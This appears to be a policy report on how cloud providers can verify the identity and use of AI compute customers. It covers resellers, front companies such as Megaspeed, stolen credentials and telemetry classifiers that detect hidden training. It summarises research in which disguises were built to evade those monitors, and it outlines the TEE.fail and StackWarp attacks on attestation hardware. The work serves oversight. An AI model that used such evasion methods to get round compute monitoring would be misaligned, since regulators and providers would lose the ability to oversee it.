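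The tactic also works better for a model than for chips. Questions to Claude don't depend on each other, so a reseller can spread millions of them across thousands of accounts. The GPUs in a large training run have to exchange results constantly over a fast network, and 1,000 GPUs rented one at a time through separate accounts would be very hard to combine into a useful cluster. A company that secretly resells computing power for training is therefore more likely to use a few large accounts.

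The imaginary company might rent 1,000 GPUs, supposedly for research, and sublet them to ten customers in blocks of 100. A check at sign-up would confirm its name and owners. The provider might also ask why a firm with four employees needs so many chips. Later, the provider might see ten unrelated sets of software and data moving to ten different places. A large company with ten research teams could look much the same, though it should be able to name the teams.

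### A hidden owner

A front company rents compute in its own name for someone who can't or won't appear as the customer. It might have local directors, a real office and valid registration papers, and its engineers would log in with their own credentials, so it would pass an identity check. Even an ownership check can miss the person behind the company if it only covers large shareholders. If five associates each held 20 percent, a rule that lists everyone with at least 25 percent would list nobody. The provider would also need to find out who gave the associates their instructions.

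In the largest known case of a Chinese company obtaining computing power through an intermediary abroad, the Chinese company was not very well hidden. The intermediary, a Singapore firm called Megaspeed, bought Nvidia chips and supplied computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in the region. CTPAT would not have admitted Megaspeed so quickly, because applicants need a history of moving cargo.

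One of Megaspeed's main customers was Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. One approval records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both approvals amended an existing agreement to supply computing power.

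The average is about $3.45 million per system, which suggests that a "system" was a whole rack. If the 440 were racks of 72 B200 chips, they would total about 1.14 billion TPP, or 95 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The headline total of $13.3 billion in contracts doesn't measure what Megaspeed sold, because it mixes contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions (The Straits Times, *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals*, 2026).

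Megaspeed clearly knew it was dealing with Apex, and a simple search would have linked Apex to Alibaba. Nvidia seems to have known about the relationship too. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* relays a claim by The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, in 2022, before Washington restricted chip sales to China. If the claim is right, the companies involved could have known who this customer was, but US officials had no list of Megaspeed's renters to consult.

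How Alibaba used the computing power is less clear. The records Reuters saw don't identify the end users, show whether Chinese firms used the chips remotely, or show any hardware reaching China, according to AsiaOne. Alibaba also has its own cloud business, so a renter's parent company may not be the end user.

The rental side of the arrangement appeared lawful at the time. The Hindustan Times reports that Washington "for years allowed" such deals. Under BIS's disputed reading of its 2023 rule, some of Megaspeed's rentals could still be unlawful, for example if Apex used more than half of a particular data center.

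Investigators suspect that chips were smuggled into China, which would have been illegal all along. Singapore says that servers declared for delivery to Malaysia may have gone elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on its export blacklist, citing a risk of diversion. The listing is not a conviction, and Megaspeed says it has complied with the law. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

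An investigator would have learned more from tracing payments than from checking a passport. Apex paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity and took some of their assets as security, according to an unnamed source in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. The same source said such prepayments are common in the business, so they don't prove control. But a chip seller has good reason to ask who a data center is for when one customer pays for much of the equipment before it arrives.

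Investigators also faced a complex corporate structure. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). The internal records include about $300 million in cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. A provider that looked only at the company it contracted with could therefore have seen one part of the group dealing with another.

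Even a direct interview can produce false answers. US and Singaporean officials interviewed Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, and inspected a site, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Singapore later barred her from the country for giving investigators inaccurate information about her role at the company, The Korea Times reports. A cloud provider's sales department, which lacks the officials' legal powers, can also be misled about a person's role at a customer company.

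### A stolen credential

When someone steals an approved customer's account, the identity check done at sign-up is still correct, and the customer wants the thief removed.

Thieves have long used other people's cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, and more recently they have used them to run AI models. In February 2025, Microsoft named several people it accused of using customers' exposed credentials to get into AI services, including its own, and reselling the access. Anyone who bought that access would have been using an honest customer's account, and neither would have known the other.

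Amazon reported in December 2025 that, in a campaign detected that November, thieves with stolen credentials had mining software running within ten minutes of getting into an account. Automated monitoring may catch this in time, but someone who waits for the monthly bill will find out too late.

Sysdig, a cloud-security company, estimated in 2024 that a thief who ran AI models through a stolen account could cost the owner more than $46,000 a day, though that is not a typical bill. By coincidence, the imaginary cluster costs about the same, $48,000 a day at $2 per GPU-hour.

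When a thief uses a customer's account, the customer usually owes the charges at first, because cloud contracts tend to make customers responsible for whatever happens under their credentials. Providers sometimes waive the charges, but often at their own discretion. A provider that always collected the full amount would have little financial reason to catch thieves early.

A sudden jump in spending is a good warning for a customer that pays by the hour, but a customer with a reserved contract may never see one. If the imaginary company leaves 200 of its GPUs idle for eight hours a night, a thief could use 48,000 GPU-hours in a month, worth $96,000, without changing the company's bill. To detect the theft, the company would have to notice that machines it thought were idle were drawing power and sending data.

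Other signs include a login from an unfamiliar device, a request for GPUs in a region where the customer has never worked, and new credentials that no administrator remembers creating. The provider can then call the customer. An honest company will say the job isn't its own and help stop it, but a company that has shared or resold its account has a reason to say that everything is fine.

A stolen account is probably a poor way to train one of the most advanced models, because the owner of a large cluster will eventually notice that its own jobs are delayed. The greater danger at that scale may be that the thief copies a model the customer has already trained. A stolen account is much more useful for smaller jobs, which can run in idle hours or on a few extra machines.

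Shipping also has stolen identities and corrupt insiders. Thieves pose as trucking companies to collect other people's loads, and drug traffickers at European ports have bought the codes that drivers need to pick up containers. A dishonest employee can copy one of these codes, like a password, without anyone noticing. But only one truck can take the container, so the theft is discovered when the rightful driver arrives and finds it gone.

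A customs program can rely on some thefts becoming obvious on their own, but a compute provider mostly can't, because a thief can use a copied cloud credential without taking anything away from its owner. The engineer in Toronto can go on working while the thief uses the same account from another continent, perhaps for months. The thief also doesn't need a truck, an accomplice at the gate or a physical presence in the country.

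### Stronger logins

The best-developed remedies are for theft. In a phishing-resistant login, the engineer's phone or security key holds a secret number called a private key. When she logs in, the provider's website sends a fresh challenge, her device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature against a matching public key. The device signs only for the website where she registered it, so if she visits a convincing fake, the thief who runs it gets nothing that can be used to log in to the real one.

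This protects the login itself. Afterwards, the provider usually gives her browser a token so that she doesn't have to log in again for every request, and a thief who copies the token may be able to use it until it expires. Scripts have a similar weakness because they start jobs with keys stored in files, and nobody is present to touch a security key.

Hardware-bound keys deal with much of this. A chip in the laptop or server holds the private key and uses it to sign requests, but is designed never to release it. A copied file or token is then useless without the machine. This makes the credential more like a container, which is in only one place at a time. A thief who takes control of the machine can still use the key while the machine is on, so the customer has to protect its laptops and servers too. The provider can also make tokens expire after minutes instead of days, which limits how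 long a thief can use a copied one.

These measures do much less when the customer wants to give an outsider access. The AI company's administrator can register a partner's security keys as easily as those of its own engineers. Hardware-bound keys do make casual sharing harder, since an engineer can't email one, and each new registration leaves a record that the provider can ask about. But they make almost no difference to a reseller that runs its customers' jobs itself, or to a front company, whose engineers can use the best security keys on their own laptops for years. Zero-trust checks on every request have the same limitation, as the earlier example of the engineer and her employer showed.

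### Making resellers name their customers

A provider could require each reseller to disclose who uses the computing power it resells, at least above some size. According to Tang and Tran, the license terms for selling H200 chips to China already require disclosure of prospective remote users.

For an honest reseller, this would solve most of the problem. The provider could check ten customers with 100 GPUs each the same way it would check one customer with 1,000. The main objection is commercial, because a provider that receives a reseller's customer list might go after those customers directly. An outside auditor could hold the list instead and tell the provider only that every customer had passed.

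Disclosure would not catch an account holder that hides its reselling. It could even encourage hiding if declared resellers faced much more paperwork than ordinary customers. An honest reseller can also pass on a false identity it failed to question, so a front company could appear on the list under its own name. Disclosure would help little against a shared account or a stolen password, except that the provider would know whom to call about the reseller's customers.

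A disclosure rule therefore needs some penalty for failing to answer, like the one in the November 2026 rule for data centers that won't answer a chip seller's questions. A provider could refuse to give a large reseller more machines until the reseller answers.

### Linking accounts

Anthropic's experience suggests that a provider can often learn more by comparing accounts than by examining each one separately. It can look for accounts that share a payment card, a network address or an unusual schedule, then check whether one organization controls them. This is the best available way to detect a reseller with thousands of small accounts or a customer that splits a big project across accounts to stay under a threshold.

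It can also produce many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has a million accounts, 20,000 of which belong to one resale network, and that a test flags 95 percent of the network's accounts and 1 percent of all others. The test would flag 19,000 of the network's accounts and 9,800 innocent ones. That would be acceptable if the provider investigated before banning anyone. But if the network had only 200 accounts, the same test would flag 190 of them and nearly 10,000 innocent ones, so about 98 percent of the flagged accounts would be innocent.

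Students at one university may share a network address, and one company may pay for many unrelated projects. Tang and Tran suggest that such monitoring may need clearer limits on what data a provider collects, how long it keeps them and who may see them. The problem is smaller among customers that rent hundreds of GPUs at a time, because the provider's staff can read their contracts and call them.

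Account linking does little about a partner that uses the AI company's own account, or a front company with one contract and one bank account, because a single account gives the provider nothing to link. It helps with theft only if the same thief uses several customers' accounts, for example from the same unusual address.

### Sharing information between providers

If providers shared warning signs, a reseller or front company that one had rejected would find it harder to start again with another. Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

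Sharing a network address that thieves are using today helps every provider and reveals little about honest customers, but the name of a company that one provider distrusts is more sensitive, because that provider may be wrong. Providers that share a warning should therefore report what somebody observed and when, and let each recipient decide for itself.

The Megaspeed case shows how long it can take for such a warning to become official. US authorities began investigating in 2024. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, according to ChinaTechNews, but the Commerce Department didn't add the company to its public blacklist until 17 months later. During that time, a supplier or data center that checked only the blacklist would not have found Megaspeed on it. A private warning from Nvidia might have prompted more questions, although Megaspeed could fairly have complained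 that nobody had proved anything against it.

Information sharing between providers is most useful for detecting theft and resale networks, which tend to leave similar traces at several providers. It can also expose a shared account if another provider has already dealt with the outsider. It is least useful for detecting a front company on its first rental, because no other provider has yet had a reason to suspect it. To find the front company's real owner, the provider has to ask who is paying for the work and who receives the results, and check the answers with someone other than the customer.

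## Can a provider tell when the approved use has changed?

Suppose the imaginary AI company is who it claims to be, and only its own engineers use the account. It told the provider that it would run a chatbot on its 1,000 GPUs, and for six months it did. Then its engineers switch 800 of the GPUs from running the chatbot to training a new model.

Machine parts stay the same in transit unless someone opens the container to swap them, so customs can use a seal on the doors to detect tampering. The AI company's engineers change what is running on the cluster many times a day as part of their normal work, so a seal that showed every change would be broken within hours. Physical inspection also helps less, because a technician looking at the company's 125 identical servers can't see what they are running, whereas a customs officer who opens a container can see what is in it.

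But the provider, unlike customs, has a record of the whole rental. How much it could learn about that Monday depends on what the record contains.

### What the provider can measure

The billing records would show nothing. The company has reserved 1,000 GPUs, and it pays for the same 1,000 before and after the change.

Data about the cluster would be more useful. When hundreds of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange results, so traffic between the servers rises. Traffic to and from the internet probably falls, because fewer people are using a chatbot on those machines. Power draw also changes. Some providers also record how busy each chip's processing cores and memory are. A customer could change its software to make these readings less revealing, but Heim and colleagues expect this would usually slow its work.

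Providers don't normally look at a customer's code and data, though doing so would settle many questions. From the outside, they can still estimate how much computing the customer has done and what kind it was, such as training a model or using one to answer queries (inference). Heim and colleagues call the first estimate compute accounting and the second workload classification.

### How much computing?

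To account for compute, a provider can start by multiplying chips, speed and time, as Egan and Heim proposed for their threshold. The imaginary cluster in the earlier example performed about 10^24 operations in a 30-day month at 40 percent of its top speed. A provider that doesn't know how busy the chips were can assume they ran at full speed, which gives an upper limit of about 2.6 × 10^24 operations.

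Even the crude figure puts a ceiling on what the company could have trained. If a model would take 10^25 operations to train, the company can't have trained it on this cluster in a month. But the same total could come from one large training run, ten small ones or a busy chatbot, so a company can change its use completely without changing its total.

Electricity is a poor measure of computing, even if a regulator that doesn't trust the provider's records puts its own meter on the power cable, where software can't falsify its readings. The energy an operation uses depends on things like the number format and where the data sit in memory, which the operator controls and the meter can't show.

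Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regulator knows each declared operation uses between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. The operator declares 100 operations and performs them as efficiently as it can, using 100 units. The regulator has to accept any reading up to 150, since an honest operator might have used that much. This leaves 50 units for hidden work. If a hidden operation uses half a unit, the operator can do 100 of them, as many as it declared, provided the machine has enough free time.

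In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated this limit from measurements of Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do in the declared format. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster format.) This is a cautious upper bound, but they also found a schedule that would hide at least 41 percent. If the same share applied to the imaginary cluster, the hidden work would be about 10^24 operations a month.

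The bound fell to 5.9 percent under the tightest restrictions considered, which included letting the regulator rerun the declared work to measure its energy use. That is a large improvement, but it requires the operator to hand over the work. A customer that objects to a provider looking at its code is unlikely to want to give an inspector a copy.

### Training or inference?

A provider has more evidence for classifying a workload as training or as answering queries, because the two use the chip differently. When a model answers a query, data pass through it in one direction, which is called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each part of the model contributed to the errors and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The software then updates the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The update uses the memory heavily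 but the processing cores less, and the chip's power draw briefly dips.

Heim and colleagues (2024) cited a classifier that could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. They doubted it would do as well in a commercial data center, since researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each false alarm meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

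The experiments have improved since then. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already produce, including temperature, power draw and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and the rest were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They tested the classifier on half-minute stretches of runs that were not used to build it. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, caught 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else. It also worked well on a type of GPU missing from the data used to build it, as long as that data covered the other eight.

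Many of the training runs were disguised. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to hide training and then taught the classifier to detect them. The final classifier averaged about 92 percent on kinds of disguise it hadn't been trained on, but it caught only 43 percent of the hardest kind, whose designers knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Disguised runs spread over several GPUs were much easier to catch, at 99.6 percent or better. This is encouraging for large clusters, although the biggest machine in the test had only eight GPUs.

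This assumes the readings are genuine. The typical cloud customer Rahman and Tajdari describe controls its own programs but not the operating system underneath. A company that rents bare machines also controls the operating system, so it could report false readings, and the provider would need some other way to access the hardware.

One way to tell is to measure the chip's electrical current from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

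They also tried four disguises. An improved classifier caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time, in each case without having seen that disguise before. It caught the fourth between 48 and 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent after Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that checks for the dip in power during a weight update. The disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 percent. At 69 percent, a one-month training run would take more than three months, and the imaginary company's rent for it would rise from $1.44 million to about $4.7 million.

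A single power meter for a whole data center would be much cheaper than a probe on every GPU, but its readings would mix the work of many chips together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used a simulation to test whether training could still be detected this way. Chips that train a model together compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, which gives the building's power draw a faint rhythm. From five minutes of readings, their method found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

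The best disguise found hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught 87 percent of these runs. In a small test with real training, the disguise also required 93 percent more computing to produce an equally good model.

These results deserve less weight than the others. The power readings came from a simulated data center, and Kimpson and colleagues had not checked the inference part of the simulation against real measurements. Other work, including large batches of inference, can have a similar rhythm.

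### Is this still the declared work?

The provider needs to notice when a customer is no longer doing the work it declared, but it doesn't necessarily need to recognize that the new work is training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) presents a test for this. The system learns only from recordings of the declared work and flags anything that looks different, so nobody has to guess in advance how a customer might cheat.

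The declared work in the experiment was running a small language model on one H200, where it read prompts, wrote answers or sat idle. On the test day, Kimpson mixed 188 complete episodes of training among the inference, the shortest lasting about five seconds. The system detected all of them, typically within three seconds of the first training step. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was active for only half an hour of that time.

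This is the closest thing yet to a seal on a computing job, but it depends heavily on the original recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the system raised an alarm almost the entire time the chip was idle. Such false alarms are annoying but obvious. However, if the customer secretly trains a model while the provider is making the recordings, the system can learn to accept training and raise no alarm. The provider would have to supervise the recordings and later run some training itself to test the system.

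The recordings also go out of date. In a side experiment, when Kimpson used short recordings of one job from a single day to check the same job on other days, the system flagged 29 percent of it as unfamiliar. Recordings from several days worked much better. A real company may serve dozens of models and change them every week, so it would have far more to record. Each change would require a new supervised session or cause a false alarm.

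An alarm also means only that the work was different. Kimpson's system reacted to training, to test programs unrelated to AI, and even to a training run that threw away all its results. The provider would still have to ask the company what happened.

### What the measurements leave out

None of these experiments shows what a model is for. Suppose the AI company first trains a shopping assistant for a Japanese retailer, and then one for a firm on a US export blacklist. The second job may use the same code on the same chips, with different data. A perfect classifier would correctly label both jobs as training. The test in the last example probably wouldn't flag the second job either, because the company declared that it would train models and is doing so.

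The reverse can happen too. The training that began on Monday may be for a better version of the chatbot, and the provider might well have approved it if the company had asked.

Rules about use often depend on finer distinctions than the one between training and inference. The November 2026 rule's exception for recommender systems depends on whether a retailer's model ranks products or writes text about them, and both are inference. Rahman and Tajdari mention an earlier system, WAVE, that distinguished different families of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. But it relied on very detailed measurements that made the work take at least 13 times as long, which few customers would accept.

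### Opening a few containers or screening every customer

A provider with records of all its customers may not be better at catching cheats than a customs agency that opens only a few containers.

Suppose customs opens 3 percent of containers at random, and a smuggler sends 20. The chance that any one container gets through unopened is 0.97, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.97^20, or about 54 percent. Customs therefore has a 46 percent chance of opening at least one. If the smuggler sends 50, the chance rises to 78 percent. (This assumes that the smuggler fills every container with contraband and that officers recognize it when they see it.)

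Suppose a provider screens 10,000 customers, of whom 10 are misusing their access. Its classifier catches 90 percent of misuse and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest customers. It will flag 9 of the 10 customers misusing their access, which is far better than customs can manage, but also about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones. Only about one in twelve flagged customers is misusing access, and the provider can't tell which from the flags alone.

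A customs officer who finds drugs in a container has more or less proved the case, whereas a flag only gives a provider a reason to investigate. At four hours per customer, investigating all 109 flagged customers would take about 436 hours. Even then, the provider might not learn whether the use has changed, because it has complete records but can't inspect the workload itself the way customs can inspect a container.

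The easiest improvement is to screen fewer customers. If all ten cheats are among the 200 biggest customers, screening only those 200 with the same classifier will still catch nine cheats but flag only about two honest customers. This is a good reason to set a high size threshold for screening, separate from the arguments about cost and privacy.

Checking twice helps less than it would if the classifier's errors were random. In that case, requiring two flags would flag about eight of the cheats and only one honest customer. But the errors aren't random, because an honest company whose work resembles training this month will resemble it next month too. Kimpson's experiment showed this when the system flagged every stretch of a permitted job that was missing from its recordings.

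Continuous monitoring creates another problem, because a monitor that works very well on one GPU could raise too many false alarms to be useful across the company's 1,000. If each GPU had its own monitor, and each monitor raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, the provider would get about 2,700 a day. The 8.8-hour rate is unreliable because it is based on only one false alarm, and a sensible provider would combine the signals before alerting anyone.

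Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which prompts questions but isn't treated as proof of a violation. The verifying role that Heim and colleagues describe would work in much the same way, with the provider following up when a customer's declaration doesn't match the classifier's result. An honest company could often explain the mismatch briefly, and a dishonest one could also try, but it would have to keep its story consistent with months of usage records.

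### Splitting the work

A customer can also make a change of use look smaller by dividing the work among several accounts or providers. Each provider's classifier might correctly recognize its share as training, but no provider could see the size of the whole project.

The speed of the cluster can reveal that a customer is splitting a training run among providers, if the customer uses them one after another. A company that does a third of the run with each of three providers may stay below a limit on total operations with each. But each provider would still see a cluster fast enough to do the whole run, which is why Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total.

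Using several providers at once has been hard because the chips in a training run have to exchange so much data. This is becoming less of a problem. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that newer training methods let groups of chips work separately for longer before they compare results. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, startups have used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Those models are small compared with the leading ones, so these results don't yet show that the methods can replace a large cluster.

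A provider might notice that a cluster keeps exchanging large amounts of data with addresses at a rival's data center, but plenty of honest companies do this too, for example to keep backup copies. As *Distributed and Decentralised Training* points out, the two providers would have a much better chance of telling whether the traffic is honest if they shared information.

The other response is to lower the threshold tenfold, which Tang and Tran discuss for a job split across ten clusters. This would worsen the false-alarm problem. If a provider has 1,000 customers above the old threshold and 10,000 above the new one, the same classifier would flag about 100 honest customers instead of 10, and most of the extra 90 would be smaller companies with fewer lawyers.

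Mueller, a skeptic cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, goes further, arguing that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing and that governing it would mean controlling all distributed computing. This seems too strong while the leading models still need enormous clusters that few companies can supply. But the paper acknowledges that large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

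### Can attestation serve as a seal?

A container seal shows that nobody has opened the doors since someone closed them, but not what is in the container. Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about what it is and what software it is running, could do a similar job for a computer.

The check works much like the phishing-resistant logins described earlier, except that the chip holds the private key. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software as it loads. Changing even one character of the software would change the fingerprint. The chip then signs the fingerprint together with the provider's challenge. The provider checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the approved software, much as an officer compares the number on a seal with the shipping papers.

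This would work well for a customer whose software rarely changes. If the AI company agreed to run only one particular chatbot program, it would need different software to train a model, and the fingerprint would no longer match. It would work badly for a company that develops AI, because its engineers constantly rewrite their code. The provider could instead approve a general-purpose program that runs whatever code the engineers give it. But then the fingerprint would stay the same whatever they ran, so the provider couldn't use it to detect a change in use.

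Attestation often comes with confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's data in memory so that even the provider's staff can't read it. Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its leading chips since the H100. The provider can still see how many chips the customer has, how long it uses them and how much power they draw, so compute accounting still works. But the provider is even less likely to find out what the computing is for.

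The same technology could also help a customer prove the type and amount of work it ran without revealing its code. A small monitoring program could run next to the code and report only whether the work was training or inference and how many operations it took. Attestation would show that nobody had altered the monitor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses this kind of check and an earlier proposal to save copies of a model's weights during training. An inspector could later repeat a short stretch of the training and see whether it leads from one copy to the next.

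Rahman and Tajdari write that a trustworthy monitor would need chip readings that nobody can tamper with, the hardware's signature on the readings sent to the inspector, and proof that the monitoring program is the original. Kimpson, Baker and Graham write that such tamper-resistant readings and attested monitoring software don't exist yet.

The underlying hardware has also proved weaker than its makers hoped. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract the secret keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With those keys, they could produce false attestations that passed the normal checks. The shipping equivalent would be stealing the machine that stamps the numbers on the seals. They also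 showed how to use the stolen keys to bypass the protection on Nvidia's GPUs. They recovered signing keys from software that an AMD server was supposed to protect, but did not extract AMD's own attestation key.

In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany published StackWarp, an attack that needed no extra device. It let someone who controlled a server with AMD processors interfere with a customer's supposedly protected program. AMD released fixes. TEE.fail is harder to fix, and the chipmakers generally say their products aren't meant to withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine.

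These attacks make attestation only slightly less useful to a provider checking on a remote customer. TEE.fail requires someone in the server room, and StackWarp requires control of the host machine. An AI company's engineers normally have neither when they work remotely, though a customer that rents bare machines has more control and deserves more caution. The attacks are a serious problem for a regulator checking on the provider, or on an AI company that runs its own data center, because the party being checked controls the building. In those cases, the regulator would also need guards, cameras or surprise visits.

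### How Microsoft found out about a customer's use

A provider sometimes learns about a change of use from the press. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft knew that Israel's defense ministry was a customer, and no front company, reseller or stolen password was involved.

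Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit within the ministry, which he did not name. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

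Smith said that Microsoft had not looked at the customer's content. Its reviewers worked from the company's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. He also thanked the Guardian, whose reporters had spoken to people with information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its customer privacy commitments.

The usage records already existed, and they supported part of the story once someone had told it. Before that, they showed a defense ministry storing a lot of data, which is normal. Microsoft had published an earlier review in May 2025 that found no evidence its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. That review addressed a somewhat different question, but it shows how easily a company can look into a customer's conduct and miss something large.

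The Microsoft case is only one case, and it concerned storage more than the kind of computing that needs 1,000 GPUs. A classifier for training and inference would not have helped detect the misuse. Microsoft needed a person who knew what the recordings were. A provider can make it easier for such people to come forward, for example by giving customers' employees a safe way to report misuse.

An outside tip usually comes late, though. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. By the time Microsoft switched off the services in September, the unit had probably already moved the recordings.

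## How long does an approval remain reliable?

An approval reflects what was true of a customer on the day of the check. How long it remains reliable depends on how quickly those facts change and how much the customer could do with the machines before the next check.

### Three or four years between checks

In the SAFE Port Act of 2006, Congress set the four-year limit for revalidating Tier 2 and Tier 3 CTPAT members. The Act also requires CBP to plan each year how many members it will revalidate and how many staff it will need. With almost 11,000 members, the four-year limit could mean up to 2,750 revalidations a year.

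The interval for air cargo is a year shorter. A facility that wants to screen cargo before it reaches the airline needs a TSA certification, which lasts about three years under the Code of Federal Regulations. To renew it, the facility must pass another TSA review. Between reviews, it must tell TSA about changes such as a new senior manager at least 30 days before they happen. If the facility moves, TSA withdraws the certification and validates the new site from the beginning.

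Shorter intervals would require more inspectors. The SAFE Port Act required the government to test the use of private validation firms for a year, with members paying the firms. TSA also planned to let private firms assess screening facilities, but it dropped this from its 2011 final rule and kept responsibility for the assessments.

CBP can tolerate four years between reviews partly because every container still arrives with a new filing and a seal, whereas a compute customer's next job may come with no new information.

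### What a cluster can do in four years

A cluster just above the threshold in the November 2026 rule has 758 H100s. Based on the TPP in the National Law Review, each can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 40 percent of their top speed, the 758 chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day, reaching a total of 10^25 in about 386 days and 3.8 × 10^25 in four years.

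Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. A customer that changed hands the day after its approval could perform nearly twice that many operations before a four-year revalidation. If it changed hands at a random time, the new owner would have two years on average before revalidation, enough for about 1.9 × 10^25 operations.

The comparison only shows scale. Hardly anyone would spend two years training one model on 758 chips, because the model would be out of date when finished. A real customer would probably divide the time among many smaller jobs.

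At the same utilization, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^25 operations in 29 days, and 100,000 would do so in three. An interval set in days could suit one customer and be far too long for another, so it makes more sense to set it in operations.

Suppose a regulator is willing to let a customer perform at most 10^24 operations after an important fact changes. The cluster of 758 chips would take about 39 days to reach that limit. If investigating the change and ending access takes a week, the regulator has to check at least every 32 days or so. With 100,000 chips, the customer would reach the limit in seven hours. Checking more often would then barely help unless the regulator could also respond faster, because the customer could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations during the week it takes to investigate and end access.

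### How often to check each fact

A company's legal identity and ownership usually stay the same for months or years. If a provider has 200 large customers and one in 20 changes owners each year (an invented rate), monthly reviews would require 2,400 checks a year to find ten changes. A full review once a year is more reasonable, but with no other checks, a new owner of the 758-chip customer could run about 9.5 × 10^24 operations before the next review.

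The provider can close much of that gap cheaply. It can require customers to give advance notice of a sale, a new parent company or a large new investor, just as TSA requires advance notice of changes at a facility. Software can also check each customer's details against company registries every month and against sanctions and export blacklists every day. The blacklists need a daily check because a government can add a company overnight, even if nothing at the company has changed.

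Staff change faster. If a customer has 100 engineers and a fifth of them leave each year, someone leaves about every 18 days. The customer should remove each person's login the day they leave, and confirm to the provider once a month that every remaining login belongs to someone who still needs it. A reseller's customer list can change just as quickly. The provider could ask for a new list every month and check any new customer above an agreed size before it gets access.

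Credentials can pass to someone else within minutes, so the provider needs to check them at every request or replace them often. It should also check again at any sign of theft, such as a sudden change of password.

The workload can change at any time, so reviewing it on fixed dates is almost useless. The provider can instead take readings continuously and have software review the job after every 10^23 operations. A review would happen just under every four days for the 758 chips and every 42 minutes for 100,000. If the readings stop matching the declared work, the provider should question the customer without waiting for the next review.

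The November 2026 rule already relies heavily on events to trigger its requirements, since a large new rental to a covered company requires a license whenever it begins. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) advises chip suppliers to consider whether their procedures would detect such changes after delivery.

The rule also sets a deadline for the monthly reports for its five-country exclusion, which are due by the first business day of the next month. But a shipment report records one delivery. If the data center takes on a different customer a year later, there may be nothing to report, because no new shipment has to occur.

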